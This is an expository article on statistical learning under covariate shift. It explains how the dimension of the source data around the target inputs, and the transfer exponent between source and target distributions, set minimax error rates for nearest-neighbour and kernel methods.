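# Nonparametric learning under covariate shift: how the geometry of the target inputs sets the achievable error rate

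## Learning from examples when the inputs change

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of inputs differs between a model's training and its later use, but the relation between input and label stays the same. (In statistics, a covariate is an input variable.) The shift arises when labelled data are plentiful for one population but the predictions are for another.

A program that reads handwritten digits may be trained on a large, general collection of labelled images and then used to read one person's handwriting. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025) motivate their analysis with this case in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*. One person's digits share a slant and a way of closing the 4, so they occupy a tiny and very regular part of the space of all images. The collection may hold millions of images but few that resemble these, and a method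 that predicts from similar examples can use only those few.

The source distribution P generated the inputs of most of the labelled data, and the target distribution Q generates the inputs the model will receive in use. The learner has n_P labelled examples from P and n_Q from Q, where n_Q is usually much smaller and may be zero. Each example is a pair (X_i, Y_i), where the input X_i is a point in space, such as the list of an image's pixel values, and the label Y_i is a number. The aim is to estimate the regression function f(x) = E[Y | X = x], the expected label at input x.

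Only errors on the target matter. For an estimate f̂ of f, the usual measure in regression is the squared error averaged over target inputs:

E_Q[(f̂(X) − f(X))²]

Comparing f̂ with f is harmless even though nobody observes f, as Zamolodtchikov (2026) points out in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*. If each label is f(X) plus independent noise with mean zero, the error in predicting actual labels equals the quantity above plus the variance of the noise, which no method can reduce.

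In classification the label is 0 or 1, and f(x) is the probability of a 1. The best possible rule h* predicts 1 wherever f(x) is at least 1/2. Even h* makes mistakes, so the fair measure of a classifier h is its excess error, meaning its error rate on the target minus that of h*. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, write it as

2 E_Q[ |f(X) − 1/2| · 1{h(X) ≠ h*(X)} ]

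where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. At an input where 90% of labels are 1, the wrong choice costs 0.8, an error rate of 0.9 in place of 0.1. Where the label is nearly a coin toss, the wrong choice costs almost nothing.

### What covariate shift assumes

Covariate shift assumes that the distribution of the label given the input is the same under P and Q, so there is a single f to learn. *Classification Tree Pruning Under Covariate Shift* (Galbraith and Kpotufe, 2023) gives the example of a drug study meant for one country, with most of the data from another country whose social makeup differs. Here the assumption means that people with the same recorded social variables respond to the drug in the same way in both countries. This is demanding, because it fails if something unrecorded affects the response and is more common in one country than in the other among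 people with the same records.

Wang and colleagues defend the covariate shift assumption for handwriting on the ground that style, resolution and strokes vary from writer to writer, while the digit an image depicts does not depend on where the image came from. This is mostly right, but some shapes are exceptions. Many Americans write a 6 with its bowl well to the right of the stem, and many Europeans write a 4 whose horizontal stroke runs up into the right-hand stem, so the two shapes can be identical. The correct label for the same image is then 6 in the American sample and 4 in the European one. No number of extra American examples will correct the mistake on European 4s, because the American labels follow a different function.

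This kind of failure goes by several names. Zamolodtchikov uses "posterior drift" for the case where the distribution of the inputs stays the same but the labels given the inputs change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses "concept shift", and its examples include changes in the diagnostic criteria for mental illness. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language models, uses "label shift" and gives the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which is negative in a review of software but positive in a review of mascara. The review suggests adding a tag for the product type to the input, which gives each tagged phrase a single meaning and turns the problem back into covariate shift. But if no source text carries the mascara tag, the source has no examples of the tagged inputs that now matter. How often label meanings change in practice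 is an empirical question, and it comes up again with neural networks after deployment.

### Three ways of averaging nearby labels

Under covariate shift, a source label is as informative as a target label at the same input. However, the source inputs may lie in different regions from the target inputs, and how much this increases the error depends on the method.

A parametric method fixes the form of f in advance. If f is a straight line, the learner needs to estimate only a slope and an intercept, and examples from anywhere along the line help. Wang and colleagues treat this as one extreme, in which all n_P + n_Q examples are useful. At their other extreme, f has no prescribed form and the source and target inputs do not overlap, so the source examples are of little or no use.

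Methods that don't prescribe a form for f are called nonparametric. Despite the name, they have settings to choose, but they don't describe f by a finite list of numbers whose length is fixed before the data arrive. The simplest ones keep the training examples and average the labels of those near the query point x.

The k-nearest-neighbour estimate averages the labels Y_(1), …, Y_(k) of the k training inputs closest to x:

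f̂(x) = (1/k) · (Y_(1) + … + Y_(k))

The Nadaraya–Watson or kernel estimate, in the plain version that Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, analyse, averages every label within a distance h of x. The distance h is the bandwidth:

f̂(x) = Σ_i Y_i · 1{‖X_i − x‖ ≤ h} / Σ_i 1{‖X_i − x‖ ≤ h}

If no training input lies that close, the estimate is zero by convention. Other kernels give nearer examples more weight.

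A partition estimate cuts the input space into cells beforehand, for instance cubes of side r, and averages within the cell A(x) that contains x:

f̂(x) = Σ_i Y_i · 1{X_i ∈ A(x)} / Σ_i 1{X_i ∈ A(x)}

Repeatedly splitting each cube into smaller cubes produces a decision tree. (Galbraith and Kpotufe average over a larger cube, which extends the cell by r on every side and so has side 3r. They do this so they don't need extra assumptions to rule out some corner cases.) All these sums are over the pooled source and target examples. Any of the estimates can be turned into a classifier by predicting 1 where f̂(x) ≥ 1/2.

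When the source has little data near x, the nearest-neighbour estimate still averages k labels, but the k-th neighbour may be far away and quite unlike x. An estimate based on a fixed ball or cell uses only nearby examples, but there may be just one, or none.

Averaging neighbours makes sense only if f changes slowly. The standard way to say so is Hölder smoothness with exponent β, for some β between 0 and 1 and some constant L:

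|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖^β for all inputs x and x′

When β = 1, this is the Lipschitz condition, which caps the slope of f. Smaller β allows rougher functions. If L = 1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, the values of f at those inputs can differ by at most 0.01 when β = 1 and at most 0.1 when β = 1/2. With β above 1, the inequality would force f to be constant, so for smoother functions mathematicians put the condition on the derivatives of f. Plain averages cannot take advantage of that extra smoothness, so Wang and colleagues fit local polynomials.

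### Ball mass, dimension and covering numbers

Let the ball B(x,r) be the set of all inputs within distance r of x. Its ball mass P(B(x,r)) is the probability that a source input lands in it. A source sample of size n_P therefore has n_P · P(B(x,r)) examples in the ball on average, and most of the theory depends on how fast this number falls as r shrinks.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a line segment of length 1, a square of side 1 or a cube of side 1, and that x is not too near the edge. The ball of radius r around x is then an interval, a disc or a solid ball, with mass 2r, πr² or (4/3)πr³. The exponent of r is the dimension. Out of 1,000 examples, a ball of radius 0.1 contains about 200 on the segment, 31 in the square and 4 in the cube. Halving the radius reduces these counts to about 100, 8 and 0.5. A ball centered at a corner of the cube has only an eighth of its volume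 inside the cube, which changes the constant but not the exponent. An uneven density also enters as a factor, at least in the well-behaved cases Zamolodtchikov studies, where the ball's mass stays within constant multiples of p(x) · r^D, with p(x) the density at x and D the number of coordinates.

The exponent need not equal the number of coordinates. If all inputs lie on a flat sheet inside the cube, a ball centred on the sheet cuts out a disc, and the mass shrinks like r² although each input has three coordinates. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, turns this into a definition that applies near a single point. A distribution P has local dimension at most d on B(x,r) if, for some constant C, every radius r′ ≤ r and every ε between 0 and 1,

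P(B(x, r′)) ≤ C · ε^(−d) · P(B(x, εr′))

Shrinking a ball by a factor ε leaves at least a fraction of order ε^d of its mass. Curved surfaces satisfy this condition when the balls are small compared with the surface's radius of curvature. So do sparse data, in which each input has at most d non-zero coordinates. The local dimension can also vary between regions, and a target distribution may well lie in only one of them.

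When the source and target dimensions are constant, we call them D and d. One person's digits probably have fewer degrees of freedom than the surrounding image collection, so d is smaller than D. The source mass around one of those digits then shrinks faster than the target mass as r decreases.

Dimension can also be defined using covering numbers. The covering number N(r) of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain it. For the unit segment it is about 1/(2r), for the square it grows like r^(−2) and for the cube like r^(−3). Galbraith and Kpotufe say that the set of possible target inputs has metric dimension at most d if N(r) ≤ C · r^(−d) at every radius. The set's Minkowski dimension is the limit of log N(r) / log(1/r) as r goes to zero, when that limit exists.

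Covering numbers depend only on the set, whereas ball masses also depend on how the distribution spreads over it. A lower bound on ball mass implies an upper bound on the covering number. Suppose every ball of radius r centred in the set has mass at least c · r^d, and pick as many points of the set as possible that are more than r apart. The balls of radius r/2 around these points do not overlap, and each has mass at least c · (r/2)^d. Since the total mass is 1, there are at most 2^d / (c · r^d) such points. The balls of radius r around them cover the set, since any uncovered point could have been added. The converse fails because a distribution can put very little mass on part of the set without changing the covering number.

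### The rate without shift

How well can any method do? Theorists usually answer for a whole class of functions at once. For each method they find the function in the class on which its expected error is worst, and then they ask which method has the smallest worst case:

inf over f̂ of sup over f of E[(f̂(X) − f(X))²]

The minimax rate is the speed at which this number falls as the sample grows. Establishing it requires showing that some method achieves the rate (an upper bound) and that no method can beat it in the worst case (a lower bound). A method may do much better than the minimax rate on an easy function.

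With n examples, no shift, and inputs spread fairly evenly over D dimensions, the rate for functions of smoothness β is

n^(−2β/(2β+D))

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved it for differentiable functions. Stone's theorem is about the error itself, which has half this exponent, and squaring gives the form above. Pathak and colleagues recover the same rate for the kernel estimate when source and target are both uniform on a cube. The derivation, a trade-off between distance and noise, is the subject of the next section. The consequences for Lipschitz functions (β = 1) are easy to compute:

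| Dimension D | Squared error shrinks like | Growth in n needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 3 | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 times |
| 14 | n^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| 26 | n^(−1/14) | 16,384 times |
| 43 | n^(−2/45) | about 5.9 million times |

The larger dimensions in the table come from real images. An image in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 150,528 pixel values, yet *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates the dimension of the collection to be between 26 and 43. *Intrinsic dimension of quantum sampling data from nearest-neighbor Hamming distances* (2026) estimates a dimension of 13 to 14 for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, while earlier estimates ranged from 7 to 15.2.

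These dimension estimates are imprecise. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight estimators on 6,742 images of the digit 1. Seven of the estimates lie between 7.9 and 15.4, and the eighth is 84.7. Because the dimension appears in the exponent of the error rate, these differences greatly change how much data is needed. Halving the error takes 32 times as many examples in dimension 8 and about twelve trillion times as many in dimension 85.

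Replacing the local average with a neural network does not by itself remove the problem. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) note in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* that the standard theory of deep networks gives the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, when f can be any Hölder function of D variables. Faster rates require f to have more structure, such as being a composition of functions that each depend on only a few variables.

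## How the training data near a point sets the error there

Fix one input x and suppose for now that all n training examples come from a single distribution P. The k-nearest-neighbour estimate at x can be wrong because the labels it averages are noisy and because f may have different values at the neighbours than at x. Taking more neighbours averages out the noise but brings in examples from farther away. How much farther depends on how many training inputs lie near x.

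### Noise and bias at one input

Write each label as the value of f at its input plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The error then splits exactly into two averages over the k neighbours:

f̂(x) − f(x) = (1/k) Σ (Y_(i) − f(X_(i))) + (1/k) Σ (f(X_(i)) − f(x))

The left-hand average is pure noise. Since the method selects neighbours by their inputs alone, the selection does not favour high or low labels, and the average has mean zero and variance σ²/k. The right-hand average is the bias. If the k-th neighbour lies at distance r_k from x, the smoothness condition caps every term of the bias at L · r_k^β. Squaring the sum and taking the expectation over the noise removes the cross term, which leaves

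expected squared error at x ≤ σ²/k + L² · r_k^(2β)

How far away is the k-th neighbour? The ball around x that contains k examples on average has the radius r that solves

P(B(x,r)) = k/n

Unless k is very small, r_k is close to this r. For instance, a ball that contains 89 examples on average contains between 70 and 108 in about 95% of samples. Kpotufe proves that if k is at least a constant times log n, then with high probability, for all inputs at once, the k-th neighbour lies within the radius at which the ball mass reaches 3k/n.

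The distribution of the inputs has now done all it will do in this argument. To get a rate, suppose that P(B(x,r)) = c · r^D for small r. If the inputs have density p(x) at x, then c is p(x) times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Solving for r gives r = (k/(cn))^(1/D), and the error bound becomes

σ²/k + L² · (k/(cn))^(2β/D)

The noise term falls as k grows and the bias term rises. They are equal when

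k = (σ²/L²)^(D/(2β+D)) · (cn)^(2β/(2β+D))

and at that k each of them equals

L^(2D/(2β+D)) · (σ²/(cn))^(2β/(2β+D))

So the best k grows like n^(2β/(2β+D)), and the squared error shrinks like n^(−2β/(2β+D)), which is Stone's rate. (Setting the two terms equal only approximately minimizes their sum. At the exact minimum, the squared bias is D/(2β) times the noise term, which changes the constant but not the exponent.) If k were fixed, the noise term would not shrink as n grows. With k = 1, for example, it would stay at σ².

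For example, suppose L = 1, β = 1 and σ² = 1/4, and 10,000 examples are spread evenly over a square of side 1 centred at x. The best k is 89, the neighbours lie within 0.053 of x, and the bound on the squared error is 0.0056. If the 10,000 examples are instead spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 centred at x, the best k is 6 or 7, but the neighbours lie up to 0.44 from x, almost as far as the nearest face of the cube, which is 0.5 away. The bound is then 0.23, about forty times as large.

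### Dimension as the growth of ball mass

The derivation doesn't use the number of coordinates, since D enters only as the exponent of ball mass. Kpotufe's theorem makes this precise for Lipschitz functions (β = 1). The inputs can belong to any metric space (a set with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality), subject to a technical condition that the balls of the space are not too complicated as a family of sets. The distribution P must be a doubling measure near x, which amounts to having a finite local dimension there.

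Take any neighbourhood B(x,r) that has mass well above k/n and on which P has local dimension at most d. Kpotufe shows that, with high probability,

|f̂(x) − f(x)|² ≤ A/k + 2L² r² · (3Ck / (n · P(B(x,r))))^(2/d)

where C is the constant in the definition of local dimension and A depends on the noise. For Gaussian noise A grows only like a power of log n. The bound has the same two terms as before, and it holds simultaneously for every x and every k above a constant times log n. It involves P only through the chosen neighbourhood. Data can be two-dimensional near x and twenty-dimensional elsewhere, and the error at x will still shrink at the two-dimensional rate if k suits that part of the space. (The best k depends on d, which nobody knows in advance; how to choose it from data is a separate problem, which comes later.)

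One of Kpotufe's examples is a curve that winds so much that it seems to fill the space around it. If that space is a square, the data look two-dimensional at large scales. But a ball whose radius r is smaller than the gap between neighbouring strands contains a piece of only one strand, so the ball's mass grows in proportion to r.

The one-dimensional rate appears only when the sample is large enough for the k nearest neighbours to lie on that one strand. Suppose the strands are 0.01 apart in a square of side 1, so that the curve is about 100 long. A ball of radius just under 0.01 then contains about 0.02 of that length, or a mass of 0.0002, and it takes roughly 450,000 examples to put 89 of them inside. With much smaller samples, the error behaves as it would for two-dimensional data. The relevant dimension therefore depends on the scale, which is determined by the sample size.

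### Why no method can do much better

The argument so far covers only one method, and a better method might achieve a smaller error with the same data. To rule this out, we construct two functions that differ at x but produce almost the same data. *Notes on Adaptive Estimation with Lepski's Method* (Hütter and Mao, 2017) gives a short version of the proof for evenly spaced inputs on a line, and the same proof works for any ball mass.

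Let one function be zero everywhere. Let the other be zero outside the ball B(x,r) and have a bump inside it:

f₁(z) = L · max(0, r^β − ‖z − x‖^β)

This bump satisfies the smoothness condition with constant L. Its height at x is L · r^β, the maximum the condition allows for a function that vanishes at distance r.

Examples outside the ball are useless for telling the two functions apart. About n · P(B(x,r)) examples fall inside, and at each of them the expected label differs by at most L · r^β, against noise with standard deviation σ. The natural measure of the evidence is the sum of the squared differences divided by σ², and on average it is at most

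n · P(B(x,r)) · L² r^(2β) / σ²

Suppose r makes this expression equal 1. If the noise is Gaussian and each function is equally likely to be the true one, even the best test picks the wrong function at least 31% of the time. Any estimate of f(x) can serve as a test if we pick the function whose value at x is closer to the estimate. So for at least one of the two functions, the estimate misses by at least half the height of the bump at least 31% of the time. The worst-case expected squared error is therefore at least 0.31 × 1/4 × L² r^(2β), or about 0.08 · L² r^(2β).

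Here r solves n · P(B(x,r)) · L² r^(2β) = σ². Choosing k to make the noise and bias terms of the nearest-neighbour estimate equal gives the same radius, because then k = n · P(B(x,r)) and σ²/k = L² r^(2β). The estimate's error is at most about 2 · L² r^(2β), so no method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a factor of about 26.

The equation gives a radius whatever P looks like around x, and the radius gives the error, so the argument doesn't require a formula for the ball mass.

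For inputs with a density and Gaussian noise, a sharper technique removes most of the factor of 26. Young (2026), in *The augmented van Trees inequality*, derives an explicit formula for the smallest possible worst-case error at a point as n grows. The formula is a known constant times

(L^(D/β) · σ² / (p(x) · n))^(2β/(2β+D))

and the true value is never above it and never below it by more than a factor of 1.69. The result covers smoothness up to β = 2. The density of the training inputs matters only through the product p(x) · n, so a region with a hundredth of the density needs a hundred times as much data for the same error. If the sample size stays the same and β = 1, the error in the sparse region is 10 times as large in dimension 2 but only 2.2 times as large in dimension 10. The milder penalty in dimension 10 is small comfort, since it arises because extra data help so little there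 in the first place.

A single bump is enough to prove a lower bound on the error at one point, but it barely affects the error averaged over all inputs. It occupies a ball of mass about r^d, so it adds only about r^(2β+d), which is of order 1/n, to the average. Kpotufe therefore fills the whole space with about r^(−d) small cones, each pointing up or down at random. A method that approximates f well has to get most of the directions right, but each cone covers too few labels for the method to do much better than guessing. The resulting lower bound for Lipschitz functions is n^(−2/(2+d)). It holds in every metric space with a doubling measure whose ball masses grow with the same exponent d everywhere, so changing the space or the distance doesn't improve the rate if d stays the same.

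### Queries from the target distribution

Suppose the training examples come from the source P and x comes from the target Q. The neighbours of x are source examples, so their distance from x depends on the source ball mass P(B(x,r)). Averaging over them still leaves a noise variance of σ²/k. Under covariate shift, f is the same for both distributions, so the bias bound also holds. The whole derivation therefore holds with n_P in place of n. Q affects the error only by determining which points x count towards it.

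With source data alone, then, the source's local dimension at target points sets the exponent. If the source ball mass is at least c · r^D around every target input, with the same c throughout, the squared error averaged over the target shrinks like

n_P^(−2β/(2β+D))

The target's own dimension d does not appear. **A lower-dimensional target inside an evenly spread D-dimensional source brings no faster exponent by itself.**

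Kpotufe proved that nearest-neighbour methods adapt to the dimension of the training data. The theorem assumes that the training inputs and the queries share one distribution, so it does not need to distinguish the dimension of the training data from that of the target data. This makes it easy to conclude, as people often do, that low-dimensional target data are enough to make learning fast, which is a mistake when the two distributions differ.

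Suppose the target inputs lie on a flat sheet inside a cube, and the source inputs are spread evenly through the cube. A ball centred on the sheet contains source examples on both sides of it, and their number falls like r³ as the ball's radius r shrinks. Essentially no source example lies exactly on the sheet, so the learner has to estimate f there from nearby examples, which are as sparse as anywhere else in the cube.

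The lower bound also carries over, so a different method would not improve the rate. Wang and colleagues apply the single-bump argument under covariate shift and find that source labels contribute evidence of order n_P · r^(2β+D) about a bump of radius r. When n_Q = 0, their minimax rate at a target point is n_P^(−2β/(2β+D)) for every d. Averaging the error over the target does not improve the rate either. About r^(−d) bumps fit along the target surface, each with target mass of about r^d, so their combined contribution to the average squared error is again of order r^(2β).

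In classification, too, source labels alone give a rate that depends on the source dimension D when the source is evenly spread, even if the target has a lower dimension d. This is less obvious because the rate that Kpotufe and Martinet prove contains d and a separate exponent for the mismatch between source and target. The mismatch exponent here is D − d, so the two add up to D. If the target inputs cover their surface evenly, the excess error shrinks like n_P^(−β(m+1)/(2β+D)), where the margin exponent m is larger when fewer inputs have labels close to a coin toss. The target's dimension starts to matter once there are target labels, because these lie on the surface.

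When the source density p is uneven, the error varies from place to place. Zamolodtchikov analyses a nearest-neighbour estimate that lets k vary with the query point x, and finds that its squared error at x is about (n_P · p(x))^(−2β/(2β+D)), up to logarithmic factors. The error on the target is the average of this over target inputs. If p(x) stays above a positive constant wherever the target has inputs, the average has the same exponent in n_P as the error at a single point.

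### The price of a tenfold improvement

Suppose β = 1 and someone wants to cut the squared error to a tenth. The noise term σ²/k has to fall tenfold, so the ball around x must contain ten times as many examples. The bias term L² r² also has to fall tenfold, so the radius must shrink by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. In dimension D the smaller ball has only 10^(−D/2) of the old mass. To end up with ten times as many examples inside it, the sample must grow by a factor of

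10 × 10^(D/2) = 10^(1+D/2)

This factor is 100 in dimension 2 and a million in dimension 10. It is larger for rougher functions. With β = 1/2, the radius has to shrink tenfold, and the factor becomes a thousand in dimension 2 and a hundred billion in dimension 10.

Under covariate shift, D is the dimension of the source around the target inputs:

| Source inputs | Target inputs | Growth in source data for a tenth of the squared error |
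|---|---|---|
| Evenly over a 2-dimensional sheet | On the same sheet | 100 times |
| Evenly over a 10-dimensional cube | Throughout the cube | 1,000,000 times |
| Evenly over a 10-dimensional cube | On a 2-dimensional sheet in the cube | 1,000,000 times |
| Half over the cube, half over the sheet | On the sheet | about 100 times |

In the last row, the source examples on the sheet give every small ball of radius r around a target input a mass of order r², and the examples from the rest of the cube hardly matter. This holds even if far fewer than half of the source examples lie on the sheet. With the earlier numbers (L = 1, σ² = 1/4, and x at the centre of both the cube and a sheet of area 1), a million source examples spread evenly over the ten-dimensional cube give an error bound of about 0.11 at x. If 1% of the million lie on the sheet, the bound is 0.0056, the same as for 10,000 examples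 in a square. It is therefore useful to know whether some part of a large training collection closely resembles the target.

Estimates put the dimension of MNIST at 13 to 14. If source data of that dimension surround one writer's digits evenly, reducing the error tenfold takes between 30 million and 100 million times as much data, however regular the writer's handwriting is. This figure applies to the worst-case Lipschitz function. Digit labels are much easier to learn, since very similar images nearly always show the same digit.

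The error is worse when the source lies on the sheet and the target fills the cube. Around a target input at distance s from the sheet, the source ball mass is zero for every radius below s. A bump of radius s centered at that input does not change any source label, so the source data cannot be used to distinguish the bump from the zero function. The worst-case squared error at that input is therefore at least L² s^(2β)/4 for every n_P. With L = 1, β = 1 and s = 0.2, this lower bound is 0.01.

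## The transfer exponent and the value of source and target labels

Target labels come from the distribution on which the predictor is evaluated, so even a few of them may be more useful than a large source sample. The number of source labels that one target label replaces depends on the transfer exponent γ, which measures how the source and target masses of a ball compare as its radius shrinks. Kpotufe and Martinet introduced γ in 2018 and published the full theory in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021.

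Let Δ be the diameter of the input space, meaning the largest distance between two inputs. The pair (P, Q) has transfer exponent γ if, for some constant C between 0 and 1,

P(B(x,r)) ≥ C · (r/Δ)^γ · Q(B(x,r))

for every radius r up to Δ and every target input x, except perhaps a set of inputs with target probability zero. Since r/Δ is at most 1, a pair that satisfies the condition for one γ also satisfies it for every larger one, and γ always means the smallest value that works. When γ = 0, the source mass of a ball is never less than a fixed fraction of its target mass. When γ = 1, that fraction can halve each time the radius halves. If no finite value works, γ is infinite.

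### The exponent in standard cases

Suppose the density of Q relative to P never exceeds 100. Then the target mass of any ball is at most 100 times its source mass, so γ = 0 with C = 1/100. Kpotufe and Martinet think this is the most studied case of covariate shift.

The density ratio can also be unbounded when γ is finite. Suppose the target is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 and the source density is proportional to |x|^γ, which vanishes at zero. The ball of radius r around zero has target mass r and source mass r^(γ+1), so the ratio of source to target mass is r^γ. Balls around other inputs have more source mass, so zero is the worst input and γ is the transfer exponent. A source density that vanishes faster than any power of |x|, such as one proportional to exp(−1/|x|), makes γ infinite.

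When the target lies on a d-dimensional surface inside an evenly spread D-dimensional source, the target mass of a ball of radius r shrinks like r^d and the source mass like r^D, so γ = D − d. As Wang and colleagues also point out, no density ratio exists in this case, because the source gives the surface probability zero. If the source density also fades near the surface, in proportion to the distance from it raised to some power a, the exponent becomes D − d + a.

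γ is infinite if the target has inputs outside the source's support (the set of inputs around which every ball has positive source mass), because small enough balls around those inputs have target mass but no source mass. The target always has such inputs when its dimension is higher than the source's.

### Why the usual distances between distributions mislead

Data that fill a D-dimensional cube can be used to learn about a d-dimensional sheet inside it, though slowly, while data on the sheet can be used to learn about the cube only to a limited accuracy. The transfer exponent reflects this difference, since it is D − d in the first case and infinite in the second. Any measure that is symmetric in P and Q must give both tasks the same difficulty.

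Total variation, the largest difference |Q(A) − P(A)| over all sets A, is symmetric in this way. Many earlier bounds on the target error add a constant times such a distance to a term that vanishes with more data, so they give no useful guarantee when the distance is large. Versions for classification restrict A to simpler sets, but the distance can still be large when the transfer exponent is small. For example, take a cube as the source and a flat slice through it as the target, and let A range over half-spaces. One side of the slice, together with the slice itself, contains all of the target and at most half of the source, so the distance is at least 1/2, even though the transfer exponent is only 1.

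The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the target. It isn't symmetric, and it seems closer in spirit to γ, but it is infinite whenever the target lies on a surface that the source gives probability zero. The two measures can also disagree in the other direction:

| Source | Target | γ | γ with roles swapped | Total variation | KL divergence of target from source |
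|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Uniform on [0, 0.01] | 0 | infinite | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| Density \|x\| on [−1, 1] | Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Uniform on a cube | Uniform on a flat slice of it | 1 | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | Normal, mean 1, variance 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Uniform on [2, 3] | infinite | infinite | 1 | infinite |

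The pair in the first row has a total variation of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, but it is the easiest pair as measured by γ because the source covers the short interval well. Total variation is the same for the slice and the two disjoint intervals, although the source is informative about the slice and useless when the intervals are disjoint.

The row with the two normal distributions shows a weakness of γ, which can be infinite even when the shift is mild. (The definition needs a small change here, because the line has no finite diameter.) Far out on the target's side, the source mass of a ball is a vanishing fraction of its target mass, so no finite γ satisfies the condition. Kpotufe and Martinet conclude that well-separated normal distributions are hard in the minimax sense for every method, but their lower bound is for the worst pair with infinite γ. Two normal distributions one standard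 deviation apart differ only mildly, and very few target inputs lie far out in the tail. Measures that average over the target rate such pairs as less difficult.

### The error rate with both kinds of labels

The bounds are for the excess error in classification. They assume that f has smoothness β, with β at most 1, and that the margin exponent is m:

Q(0 < |f(X) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ constant · t^m for every t

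With m = 0 this says nothing. Over all pairs with transfer exponent γ, the smallest achievable worst-case excess error is of order

(n_P^(d0/(d0+γ/β)) + n_Q)^(−(m+1)/d0)

The number d0 depends on how the target spreads its mass:

- If every ball of radius r around a target input has target mass of at least order r^d, then d0 = 2 + d/β.
- If the target can have any distribution on a set with covering numbers of at most order r^(−d), then d0 = 2 + m + d/β.

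The upper and lower bounds agree up to constants, apart from a logarithmic factor in a boundary case with β = 1. For evenly spread targets, the lower bound requires βm ≤ d, which is a mild restriction. If f passes through 1/2 at some target input, then f is within order t of 1/2 on a ball of radius t^(1/β) around that input, and this ball has target mass of order t^(d/β). Unless f is exactly 1/2 on much of the ball, the margin condition can't hold with m larger than d/β.

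The sum in the brackets is the effective sample size, the number of target labels that would give the same rate. Each source label counts as one target label when γ = 0, but all n_P together count as about one when γ is infinite. For any γ in between, the excess error still goes to zero with source labels alone, and it can do so quickly. Suppose the target is a four-dimensional slice of a five-dimensional cube, with β = 1 and m = 3. Then γ = 1, and with no target labels the excess error shrinks like n_P^(−4/7). This is faster than n_P^(−1/2), although the total variation distance between source and target is 1.

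Pooling the source and target samples improves only the constant, not the rate. The sum of the two effective sample sizes is at most twice the larger one, so discarding the sample with the smaller effective size leaves the rate unchanged. Zamolodtchikov finds the same for regression, where the combined rate is essentially the better of the source-only and target-only rates, except in configurations where the two sample sizes appear in the rate as a product.

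### How nearest neighbours reach the rate

The upper bound comes from a k-nearest-neighbour classifier on the pooled sample. The classifier can choose wrongly at x only if its estimate f̂(x) and the true value f(x) lie on different sides of 1/2, and then |f̂(x) − f(x)| is at least |f(x) − 1/2|. So if the estimate is within t of f at every target input, the classifier makes avoidable mistakes only where f is within t of 1/2. Such inputs have probability of order t^m, and the excess error at each is at most 2t, so the overall excess error is at most of order t^(m+1).

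Noise contributes about 1/√k to t. The bias depends on the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours in the pooled sample. Bounding these distances using only the source examples, or only the target examples, would ignore the other sample, so Kpotufe and Martinet adapt a trick from the theory of ordinary nearest neighbours. They split the pooled sample at random into k batches, each with n_P/k source examples and n_Q/k target examples, and find the nearest neighbour of x in each batch. The true k nearest neighbours are, on average, no farther from x than these k different examples, so the average over the batches bounds the bias.

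The distance to a single nearest neighbour is easy to handle. It exceeds r exactly when every example in the batch misses the ball B(x,r), which has probability

(1 − P(B(x,r)))^(n_P/k) · (1 − Q(B(x,r)))^(n_Q/k)

Both samples appear in one expression, and the definition of γ gives a lower bound for P(B(x,r)) in terms of Q(B(x,r)). If the target is evenly spread, the masses are at least of order r^(d+γ) and r^d. The probability is therefore small once n_P · r^(d+γ) + n_Q · r^d is well above k, and the bias is about r^β for the radius r at which this sum equals k. The noise and the bias are equal when k = r^(−2β). With all constants set to 1, this gives

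r^(2β+d) · (n_P · r^γ + n_Q) = 1

The bracket in the bound is the effective sample size. Each source label counts as r^γ of a target label, where r is the radius over which the method averages. With source labels alone, r = n_P^(−1/(2β+d+γ)) and the bracket equals n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+d+γ)), which is the power of n_P in the bound, written without d0.

When the target can have any distribution, some target inputs have very little target mass around them, and no single t works for all of them. Such inputs can't be too common, because the average of 1/Q(B(X,r)) over the target is at most the covering number at radius r/2. The target can be covered by that many balls of radius r/2. Whenever X falls in one of them, B(X,r) contains that whole ball, so each ball adds at most 1 to the average. The proof uses this average to bound the error from distant neighbours, but that part of the bound no longer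 benefits from the margin condition, so d0 grows by m.

The best k is of order (effective sample size)^(2/d0). For general targets this is smaller than the best k for regression, because d0 includes m. Kpotufe and Martinet showed that one k for the whole space is enough, which was new even without covariate shift. Earlier methods with this rate either chose a separate k at each query or needed more than polynomial computing time. Setting the single k requires γ, d, β and m, which are unknown in practice; a procedure described later does not need them.

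### Why knowing the input distributions does not help

The lower bound again uses many small bumps that point up or down. The proof divides the space into cubes of side r and picks M of them. In the middle of each chosen cube, f is above or below 1/2 by an amount of order r^β, and it returns to exactly 1/2 towards the edge.

In a chosen cube, all target inputs lie in the middle, where the source density is only r^γ times the target density. The definition of γ at larger radii requires the cube to have more source mass than this, so the construction puts the rest in an outer ring. In the ring f is exactly 1/2, so the labels are coin tosses and carry no information about f in the middle.

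If the middle of a cube has target mass w, the evidence about whether it is high or low is of order

w · r^(2β) · (n_P · r^γ + n_Q)

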